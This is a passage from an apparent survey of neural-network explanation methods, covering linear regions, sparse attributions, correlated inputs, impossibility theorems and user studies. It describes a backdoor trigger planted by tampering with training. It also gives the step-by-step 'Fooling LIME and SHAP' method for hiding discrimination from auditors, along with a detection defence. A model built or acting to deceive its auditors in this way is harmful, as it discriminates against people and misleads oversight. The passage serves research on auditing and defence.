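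*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) does the same for a plane. The user picks a polygon in input space, often one that contains three training images. Each first-layer unit that switches within the polygon cuts it along a straight line. Inside each resulting region, the layers so far are linear, so the next layer's units also cut it along straight lines. After the last layer, the program has found every linear region and the exact decision boundary within the polygon.

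The number of regions that n lines make in a plane grows at most as n². SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a single layer of 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions, which is about 400 times as long per region. On one plane through pictures of handwritten digits, the network's boundary between 2 and 3 included images that clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place.

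Slices with more dimensions quickly become impractical. A layer of 1,000 units can cut a plane into about 500,000 regions and a three-dimensional slice into about 167 million. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future work. The methods also need piecewise linear layers, so they don't apply exactly to networks with smooth activations or to the attention layers of language models.

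An exact picture of the function on one plane describes it only on that plane. The worked example shows this, although it isn't a ReLU network. On the plane through the origin where only x₁ and x₂ vary, the function is 2x₁ + x₂, which is linear. Six planes through the origin vary exactly two of the four inputs, and the interaction between x₃ and x₄ appears on only one of them. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 such planes, plus infinitely many tilted ones. If the function's steepness is limited, its values on a plane also constrain its values nearby, but the constraint weakens with distance.

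### Explanations from linear regions

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the whole linear region around one input, so they don't have to choose a slice. They record which units are on and which are off. Each unit gives one inequality that must hold for the unit to stay on or off, and together these inequalities define the region. Further inequalities keep the chosen output higher than the others. To shorten the list, they solve a linear program for each inequality and drop any inequality that the rest imply.

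For the 20-year-old applicant, the score unit is off and the premium unit is on, which gives two inequalities:

- 1.7·age − income ≥ 3
- 2·age − 1.3·income > −3

The first condition alone makes the score zero. The second concerns only the premium, but stays on the list because it helps define the region. Woods and colleagues call such a list minimally complete. It is minimal as a description of the region, but can include conditions irrelevant to the decision.

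One way to explain why the network did not choose some other output is to find a nearby region where it would. The search flips one unit's state and checks whether the resulting region exists and can produce that output. If no single flip works, it tries pairs, then sets of three. With 1,000 units there are 166,167,000 sets of three, as many as there are for 1,000 input features, and the worst case is 2ⁿ combinations for n units. The method therefore replaces a search over sets of inputs with a similar search over sets of units. The region that takes the fewest flips also may not be the nearest in input space, because crossing a distant boundary can take one flip while crossing a nearby corner takes several.

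The amount of computation also grows with the number of inputs. Woods and colleagues would like to give readers the corners of a region, which show the range of each input, but a box in D dimensions has 2ᴰ corners, or about a million with 20 inputs. They treat 2ᴰ as the maximum for any region, which is too low because a region with slanted sides can have more. For example, a hexagon has six corners in two dimensions, where 2ᴰ is four. If a reader needs only the ranges, two linear programs per input would find the lowest and highest values without listing any corners. The resulting box would be easy to read, but it would also contain points outside the region.

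The inequalities are also hard to read when there are many inputs, since each one generally includes every input. For the colour image, a single inequality would have 150,528 terms. Woods and colleagues suggest reducing the number of inputs first, or training the network so that most of its weights are zero. Sparse weights would shorten the first layer's inequalities, but an inequality from a deeper layer combines the weights of all the layers before it, so it can still include most of the inputs.

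## What the restrictions hide

An explanation that names five inputs can describe those five accurately and still leave out most of what the model does. A low-dimensional summary can fail in the same way if the model behaves differently on a few inputs.

### Evidence spread over many inputs

A model adds up one input with weight 1 and a thousand inputs with weight 0.1 each. The squared entries of its gradient sum to 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11, so the input with weight 1 accounts for only 1/11 of the total, or 9.1%. The best five inputs account for 9.5%, and four of them are arbitrary choices because a thousand inputs tie for second place. Raising every input by 1 raises the output by 101, and the input with weight 1 contributes 1 of that.

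A low-dimensional subspace avoids this problem. The model is linear, so a single direction describes it completely, although that direction has 1,001 non-zero entries.

Long sufficient input subsets at least show that a decision has no short explanation. Carter and colleagues show that for a linear model their procedure puts the inputs with the largest contributions into the first subset. Suppose every input equals 1, masking sets an input to 0, and the decision needs an output of 50. The first subset then contains 491 inputs and the second contains 500. Nobody could read either list, but a method with a fixed limit of five inputs would return five with no sign that more were needed.

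Real models can also have more evidence than they need. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. On 300 yes/no questions, the accuracy of one such model, LLaVA, fell from 94% to 88% when the researchers blacked out half of each picture, and to 78% when they blacked out three quarters. With no picture, the model answered "no" every time and scored 50%. The gradual decline suggests that for most questions the model could find enough evidence in more than one part of the picture. Naming one small region as the reason for an answer would then be misleading, even if that region were sufficient.

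### Inputs that move together

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real case. Three different models then look the same on the data.

| Model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first two output columns occur in real data, so a surrogate fitted to real cases cannot show which input the model uses. With an L0 penalty, the choice between x₁ and x₂ is random. The L1 penalty is 2 for all three formulas, and the L2 penalty is lowest for the third. The explanation therefore depends on the penalty and on chance. Running the model at (1, 0) would show which input it uses, but that input does not occur in real data.

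If two inputs are copies of each other and the model needs only one, removing one input at a time would make both appear irrelevant, while searching for sufficient subsets would return each copy separately.

A model can also come to rely on a different copy each time it is trained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and report that SHAP rankings were unstable in 68% of them when the model was retrained with a different random seed. Their central argument is that if two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both. The imbalance within a pair depends on the type of model. The lasso can give all the weight to one feature and none to its near-copy. For boosted trees, the idealised ratio between the two is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation, so it is about 5 at ρ =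 0.9. Caraker and colleagues had to adjust this formula to fit their experiments, and other researchers have yet to confirm the survey's figures.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. This gives a stable account of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it doesn't explain the model a bank has deployed. That model may use only income even if half of the retrained models use the ratio of debt to income, so the changed ranking may be correct for it.

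A more direct remedy is to change correlated inputs together. Raising both x₁ and x₂ by 1 adds 2 to the output of all three models in the table, so the data determine the pair's combined effect. The explanation should then attribute the effect to the pair without specifying how much each input contributes. This works less well when many inputs are partly correlated, as they often are in engineering. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) list highly correlated inputs among the conditions that explanation methods still handle poorly.

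### Behaviour that averages bury

The AGOP weights each gradient by how often it occurs. Suppose a model has a gradient of length 50 along some direction, but only on one input in 10,000. That gradient adds only 50² / 10,000 = 0.25 to the average. The leading direction in the worked example f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ has an eigenvalue of 5. The rare direction would rank far below it, although its effect is more than 20 times as strong where it occurs.

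A sample of 320 gradients has about a 3% chance of including even one of these inputs, so it usually misses the rare direction altogether. If one does turn up, it adds 2,500 / 320 = 7.8 to the estimate, which exaggerates the rare direction and ranks it first. A 95% chance of including at least one such input requires about 30,000 gradients.

The error bound given by Cui and colleagues is also an average, so it doesn't rule out large errors on rare inputs. A mean squared error of 1 allows an error of 100 on one input in 10,000. That may be acceptable in a fast approximation to a simulation, but not if the rare input makes an aircraft turn the wrong way.

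Hidden triggers are harder still to find. Someone who tampers with training can make a model behave normally until a particular pattern appears in the input. As a simple case, add this term to a model whose inputs lie between 0 and 1:

50 · max(0, x₅ + x₆ + x₇ − 2.9)

If the three inputs never add up to more than 2.9 in ordinary data, the term and its gradient are zero on every ordinary input, so gradients from ordinary data cannot reveal it. If all three inputs start at 0.5, raising one or two of them to 1 has no effect, but raising all three adds 5 to the output. A search over sparse changes could find this trigger if it allowed three inputs to change, but it would have to try the right three.

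Rare failures that nobody caused deliberately can have the same form, for example when a medical model goes wrong only for an unusual combination of test results. An analyst can improve the odds of finding them by recording the largest gradients as well as the average, and by deliberately sampling unusual cases. Palar and colleagues similarly recommend using a global analysis to find the main trends and then examining failures and anomalies locally. These steps help only if the analyst has some idea where to look, or a search that can reach the region where the failure occurs.

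### Inputs the model never meets

Changing a few inputs while holding the rest fixed can break the relationships between them. Suppose two inputs each have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 0.14. Raising one input by 1 shifts this difference by about seven standard deviations, which would almost never happen in real data. Raising both by 1 leaves the difference unchanged and shifts their sum by one standard deviation, which is ordinary, so this change is more realistic even though it is less sparse.

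A dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminate on real cases and look harmless to an auditor who uses either method:

1. Start with a biased classifier. Theirs used only race or, on German Credit, only gender.
2. Generate altered inputs in the way LIME or SHAP does, and train a random forest to tell them from real ones.
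3. Send inputs that look real to the biased classifier, and the rest to a harmless one that uses some other feature as a decoy.

LIME and SHAP mostly query the model on altered inputs, so they mostly describe the harmless classifier. The table gives the share of test cases in which a single decoy replaced the sensitive feature as the most important one. The last two columns show how often the disguised classifier matched the biased one's decisions on real cases.

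| Dataset | Bias hidden from LIME | Bias hidden from SHAP | Same decisions, LIME attack | Same decisions, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

Deceiving LIME changed none of the model's decisions, while deceiving SHAP changed up to a quarter of them. The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of kernel widths, so tuning the width would not have exposed it. The experiments used models built to deceive, so they don't show that LIME's explanations of ordinary models are this misleading. But ordinary models also have no training data to govern their behaviour on the perturbed inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so an explanation based on those inputs may describe behaviour that never occurs in use.

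*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) later proposed a defence in which the auditor collects real cases and compares the model's decision on each input with its decisions on the nearest real cases. If these disagree much more often for the explainer's altered inputs than for real ones, the model may be treating the altered inputs differently. Carmichael and Scheirer report that this method detected the attack on real datasets and helped recover the hidden features. A model that wasn't built to deceive can also behave oddly on unusual inputs, so a positive result calls for investigation but doesn't prove intent.

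Some other defences keep the altered inputs closer to real data, which removes the clue the attack relies on. One of these, CLIME, needs experts to specify which combinations of input values are possible, and it works only with discrete data. *SHLIME* (2025) proposed further protections for LIME and SHAP.

### Confidence in meaningless pixels

Masking most of an image also creates an input unlike anything in the training data. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied sufficient input subsets to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the 5% of pixels that backward selection removed last, about 51 of 1,024, and blanked out the rest. One network, ResNet20, classified these masked images with 92.5% accuracy, the same as for whole images. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy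 was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people shown the selected pixels averaged 19%.

The researchers call this overinterpretation, when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people can see nothing relevant. They also found it on ImageNet, where a network needed on average only 9% of a picture's pixels to be at least 90% confident. These pixels often lay near the border, outside the object, and for some pictures of traffic lights they showed only sky.

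To check whether the remnants contain real patterns, Carter, Jain and colleagues trained new networks on them. These networks reached 92.5% accuracy on the matching remnants of test pictures, compared with 50% for networks trained on random pixels. The researchers conclude that the selected pixels carry valid statistical signals. But the selection used the original network's predicted class, so the positions of the surviving pixels could reveal the class. If the selection tended to keep pixels at the top of plane pictures and at the bottom of ship pictures, a new network could tell the two apart without using the pixels' colours. Random positions carry no such information, so the comparison with random pixels doesn't rule out that the new networks relied on position.

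These subsets also depend heavily on the particular network. One ResNet18 network classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, while a second network of the same design, trained on the same data, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Averaging several networks made the sufficient subsets larger, as did randomly blanking out a fifth of the pixels during training and testing. For ResNet20, this blanking lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on corrupted ones from 69% to 75%. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) later linked using more evidence to higher accuracy.

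*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested whether vision-language models need the image to answer questions. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 4,751 questions with and without the image. At least one model was right without the image on 46% of the questions. This is a lenient standard, because five independent guesses among four options would include a correct one 76% of the time.

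The result also depends heavily on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions designed to be unanswerable from the text alone. Six open models scored 40–69% on the basic version with the image and 5–9% without it. This fits Carter, Jain and colleagues' view that the benchmarks are partly at fault, since a model can exploit a shortcut only if the data contain it.

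A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its input contains enough evidence. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced pictures with detailed captions, which lowered accuracy but left confidence high. The calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.09 to 0.25. A sparse explanation has the same weakness if it counts a subset of the input as sufficient because the model remains confident.

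### Impossibility results for feature attribution

The failures so far depend on the data or on how someone built the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline, such as the training data or a blank image. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the theorem as showing that the two cannot coexist.

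The theorem concerns questions about the model's behaviour near the input being explained, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature has any effect there. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(x) minus the average baseline output. If x = 1 and the baseline is 0, the score is f(1) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Effect of raising x slightly from 1 |
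|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| min(4x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| \|x − ½\| | ½ | ½ | 0 | output rises |

The first three models have the same score but behave differently. The fourth has a score of zero even though the feature matters. A small ReLU network can represent each of them. The score compares the model's outputs at the input and at a distant baseline, so it doesn't constrain how the output varies in between.

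Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features. Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours near x. Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of correct decisions when the first or the second behaviour is the true one, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which is what a coin toss achieves. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around x, that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to bend sharply outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the last condition. Linear models don't, and for them the scores do give the right answer.

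This worst-case result shows that a score alone can't justify a conclusion about local behaviour, but not how often such conclusions are wrong for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The tabular results matter more, because the image tests changed one pixel at a time and people rarely want the effect of a single pixel explained.

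Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that made this mistake. It took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, but the fourth model in the table shows that this inference is invalid.

Keeping only the largest SHAP scores gives a sparse explanation with the same limit. The theorem does not cover gradients or LIME because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a feature has an effect over a small enough step, but how small the step must be depends on the model. They also cite Fokkema and others, who proved that methods whose scores vary continuously can give wrong advice near a decision boundary, and Han and others, who proved that every explanation based on altered inputs fails to match the model in some neighbourhood.

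The way out is to ask a precise question and run the model. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and we want to know whether it changes by at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. If we test n random values and report an effect only when we see one, we never report a false effect, and the chance of finding a real one is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten features that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works better for questions about a few named inputs, such as a watermark, than for finding unknown ones.

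### Tests outside the chosen directions

An analyst can still check whether an explanation has left out something important. The simplest way is to use the explanation to predict the effects of held-out changes, which played no part in finding it, and then run the model to compare. Suppose the explanation for the model with a thousand small weights names only the largest input. The analyst would predict no effect from raising each of the other inputs by 0.1, but the output rises by 10. Changing only the named input would not have revealed this omission.

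For a low-dimensional explanation, the matching test measures the slope along random directions outside the subspace. To get each direction, we take a random vector, subtract the part that lies in the subspace and scale the rest to length 1. The average squared slope equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues divided by the number of discarded dimensions. In the worked example with only (2, 1, 0, 0) kept, this average is 2/3, so multiplying by the 3 discarded dimensions gives the discarded total of 2 without computing any eigenvectors.

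Random directions are a good way to detect that the subspace has missed a steep direction, even if they are a poor way to find the steepest one among thousands. If a single hidden direction has a slope of 50 and there are 1,000 discarded dimensions, a random direction among them typically has a slope of about 1.6, whereas the slope would be zero if the explanation were complete. The test works only from starting points where the hidden direction is active. Small steps from ordinary inputs would never set off the three-input trigger, whatever their direction.

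Checking subgroups separately can supply those starting points. In the earlier example, a gradient of 50 on one input in 10,000 contributed 0.25 to the overall average. If all those inputs belong to a group that makes up 1% of the data, the average within the group is 25, and the hidden direction ranks first. Useful groups include classes, sites, demographic groups and the model's own errors. Carter, Jain and colleagues found that misclassified pictures had consistently smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, a difference that an average over all pictures would largely hide.

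The same check shows that some tasks need images much more than others. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the image added 77 percentage points of accuracy on questions about documents and about one point on a set of medical exam questions. Scores for some tasks in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) fell by up to 60 points without images, while others barely changed. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, the model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images. But an unchanged score doesn't always indicate a shortcut, since all three models scored zero on another task with and without images.

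A subgroup check would also have caught the classifiers that fooled LIME. On the COMPAS data, the disguised classifier made the same decision as the biased one in every real test case, and the biased one decided by race alone. A table of real decisions by race would have shown the discrimination without using altered inputs, which the classifier could detect.

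## Whether short explanations help people

A sparse explanation leaves out part of what a model does, but it should be easier to use, which can mean that people read it faster, like it better, predict the model more accurately from it, or notice more of the model's mistakes. Researchers have measured all four, and an explanation that does well on one can do badly on another.

### What the memory experiments measured

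The limit of about seven items that Sun and colleagues cite goes back to George Miller's 1956 paper on short-term memory. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) says that Miller mainly reviewed other people's studies. In some, people heard or saw a list once and immediately repeated it in order. Their memory span was the longest list they got right half the time. Other studies tested how many values people could tell apart on a single scale, such as the pitch of a tone. Both limits were near seven, which Miller discussed as a coincidence.

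An item on such a list can be a chunk, a group that the person treats as one unit. Gilchrist's example is AWOLNASAMIA, which has eleven letters but is three chunks to anyone who knows the acronyms AWOL, NASA and MIA. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at three to five items when people get little help from grouping or long-term memory, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*.

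Psychologists still disagree about how many items working memory can hold. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments comparing a four-unit model with a seven-unit one. There may be no fixed limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a rival theory in which people can store any number of items, but remember each one less precisely as the list grows.

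None of these experiments sets a limit for a written explanation, because the reader can look at it again. To work out 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ from a printed formula, a reader needs to remember a running total and the current term. A formula with 20 terms would take longer, but the reader wouldn't have to remember all 20 at once.

Memory matters more when people can no longer see the explanation, for example when a loan officer recalls it later in a meeting. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) tested people on word lists of different lengths. They made more errors with longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and rarely by choosing one that had not been on it. The loan officer might similarly remember which features mattered but mix up their weights, although Oberauer did not test explanations.

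### Speed and preference

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length and form of explanations directly. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system had used them to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. Nobody knows what aliens eat, so participants had to rely on the rules. They answered three kinds of question:

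- Simulation: what would the system recommend?
- Verification: does this recommendation fit the rules?
- Counterfactual: if one observation changes, does the answer change?

The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over an answer. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time and on perceived difficulty, which participants rated from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

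| Change | Time, medicines | Time, meals | Difficulty, medicines | Difficulty, meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| One more recurring combination of conditions | +6.0 s | +5.9 s | +0.18 | +0.25 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Counterfactual question instead of simulation (length experiment) | +21.0 s | +13.7 s | +1.01 | +1.04 |

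People used shorter explanations faster and preferred them, but the effect of length was modest. Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds and 0.4 points of difficulty. After correction for multiple tests, the effect of length on time was significant in only one of the two settings, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. The type of question mattered more than the number of lines. Counterfactual questions were the hardest, which is a problem for methods that explain a model by changing its inputs, because they are meant to answer such questions.

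None of the changes to the explanations significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder explanations probably slowed them down instead of causing more errors. Participants may have preferred short explanations partly because, as Lage and colleagues point out, online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

In their experiments, Lage and colleagues either wrote out a recurring combination wherever it occurred, or defined it once under a name and then used the name. Naming it made the individual rules shorter, but people took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer. A direction that combines several inputs, such as "three parts income to one part savings", also gives the reader a new concept to learn, so naming it may not make a low-dimensional explanation any faster to use, at least for someone who reads it only once.

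### Predicting what the model will do

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The two-feature model was

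price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same prediction after rounding, and every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, about 1,000 people used a model and another 252 had none. Those with a model guessed each of its predictions before seeing it. People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed more accurately than the other three groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations (converted from the reported t = −12.06). The result was the same in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and used prices scaled down to typical American levels.

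The same statistics imply that, with two features, showing people the weights reduced their average error by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with having them learn from examples. With eight features, showing the weights may have increased the error slightly, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested sparsity inside a network. An image classifier's last layer typically computes a weighted sum of features that earlier layers extracted. Wong and colleagues replaced this layer with a sparse one. On ImageNet, the sparse layer used 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

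They then showed online workers five features that the layer used for an unnamed class, each with its weight and images to illustrate it. The workers had to pick which of three pictures the network would score as most likely to belong to that class. Across 1,000 tasks for each type of layer, they were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

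Both groups saw five features, so the explanations differed in how much of the model they could represent, not in length. When Wong and colleagues let each layer use only its ten largest weights per class, the sparse layer's accuracy was 69.8% and the dense layer's was 58.5%. The result supports building a sparse layer into the model rather than listing the top five features of a dense one. The features are also internal to the network rather than inputs, so someone who can predict what it will do from pictures of feathers and glass bottles still doesn't know which pixels to change.

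In the other two studies, participants saw either a two-line set of rules that fully described a simple system or a two-feature formula that was the whole model. Most sparse explanations are incomplete, so these studies cannot show that they would help as much. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulesza and others in which completeness was important for understanding a recommendation system. To test sparse explanations properly, researchers would need to keep the model fixed, vary how many of its inputs the explanation names, and ask people to predict the effects of changing both named and unnamed inputs.

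### Catching the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected that people who understood the model would use it better. On ordinary apartments, people shown the short, visible formula followed the model no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box (a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.5). Those shown the formula reported more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this did not change their estimates, and the difference nearly disappeared in the second experiment. On average, participants in both groups would have done better by copying the model's prediction.

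People predicted the model's output best when they could see the two-feature formula, but seeing it did not help them catch a mistake. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula gives about $1.5 million, mostly because of the bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The number of features made no significant difference in the first experiment (p = 0.29).

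The third experiment suggests that it helps if people write down their own estimates of all the prices before they see the model. When they did this, those who then saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting it than those who didn't. In the fourth experiment, all 800 participants used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed about 0.35 standard deviations closer to the bad predictions, but with it there was no significant difference.

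The researchers attribute this to information overload, saying people were too busy reading the weights to notice that the apartment was strange. This fits the effect of the warning, but two weights and a constant are not much information. Seeing the calculation may instead have made the price look justified, which a warning would also counteract. In practice, a warning requires a program that can recognise unusual cases.

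Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether explanations help people choose the better of two models. Each of their 796 participants compared ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and the Los Angeles model did worse. The explanations were bar charts showing 1 to 19 features. One group unknowingly saw placebo charts with random feature importances.

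The placebo group chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people who saw SHAP scores and 54.2% and 50.9% for people who saw the weights of the two kinds of linear model. Dinu and colleagues suspect that some participants just picked the model with the smaller error on the example they were shown. Without a placebo group, researchers could easily have credited the explanations with that success.

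Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices. Their estimate was 0.02 on a log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If that is the effect of one extra feature, going from one feature to 19, the full range, could take someone who is right half the time to anywhere between 37% and 75%. The study therefore doesn't establish that length is unimportant for this task.

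An analyst who studies a model in advance may benefit more than someone who uses it case by case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the weights that their model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used this to design their misleading apartments. Wong and colleagues inspected the sparse last layer of a language model that other researchers had trained to detect toxic comments without relying on references to religion, nationality or sexuality. They found that the model now treated such words as evidence that a comment was not toxic. To confirm this, they added the word "christianity" to three toxic comments. The scores fell only slightly, by 0.03 to 0.06, but this took them from just above the 0.5 threshold to just below it.

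People can also like explanations that don't help them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment by van der Waa and others with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not make participants better at predicting the right answer, and participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical software by Bussone and others, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to over-rely on the software. Short explanations, or none, avoided the over-reliance but lowered trust, though lower trust may help people catch errors.

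### How people change an image themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce their own explanations, whereas most user studies ask people what they think of a machine's. They took 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified and gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing program. For each digit, the students saw the network's label and the correct one, then edited the image to help the network classify it correctly. The researchers also ran four counterfactual algorithms on the same digits.

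The students made larger changes than three of the four algorithms, measured by either L1 or L2 distance (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The exception was Revise, which searches the internal representation of a generative model instead of changing pixels directly. Its changes were larger than the students' in L1 distance and about the same in L2. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. Their changes were smaller than the other students' but still larger than the three algorithms'.

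The network also gave the correct class a higher average probability after the students' edits (0.94) than after the algorithms' edits (0.33 to 0.66). The algorithms are designed to stop once the prediction changes, so their pictures end up close to the decision boundary.

The researchers compared each algorithm's picture with the average of all the students' pictures for that digit. Averaging can smooth out individual quirks and make the average picture look more typical of its class than any one student's picture. This weakens the researchers' further claim that people aim for a prototype, a highly typical example of the correct class. Averaging cannot exaggerate the size of the edits, because the average picture is never farther from the original than the individual pictures are on average.

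There are simpler reasons for the difference in size than Delaney and colleagues' conclusion that people don't explain by making minimal edits. The students could not see how the network's output changed as they drew, so they could not find the smallest edit that worked. They also had only a pen and an eraser, while an algorithm can change many pixels very slightly. The study also did not test whether people can interpret minimal counterfactuals, though Sun and colleagues cite it as evidence that they cannot. The students drew explanations and did not have to interpret any.

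In a small pilot that helps show what the students were doing, five people edited 30 misclassified sketches of everyday objects. When the network classified a helicopter as a mushroom, they added rotor blades. This edit changed many pixels but only one part of the helicopter, so it was sparse in the terms a person would use to describe the picture. The algorithms that produced a result for that sketch changed a few pixels too slightly for a person to see.

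## Alternatives to sparse and low-dimensional directions

Neither a few pixels nor a few fixed combinations of pixels can describe the change that adds rotor blades to a sketch of a helicopter, because the blades cover different pixels in every sketch. Other methods drop the requirement that directions be sparse, the requirement that they be low-dimensional, or both. They may score every input, use curved coordinates, use a generative model to determine which changes are possible, or look for directions inside the network instead of in its input.

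### A score for every input

A dense attribution gives every input a score. The simplest kind multiplies each input by its gradient, but this fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

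Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The baseline represents an absence of evidence, such as a black picture, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is the completeness property in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues.

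For f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ at (1.5, 1, 2, 2), with a baseline of zeros, the scores are 3, 1, 2 and 2. The method splits the product's contribution of 4 equally between x₃ and x₄. The function 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ has the same scores at the same input, so even a complete set of scores doesn't show whether inputs interact.

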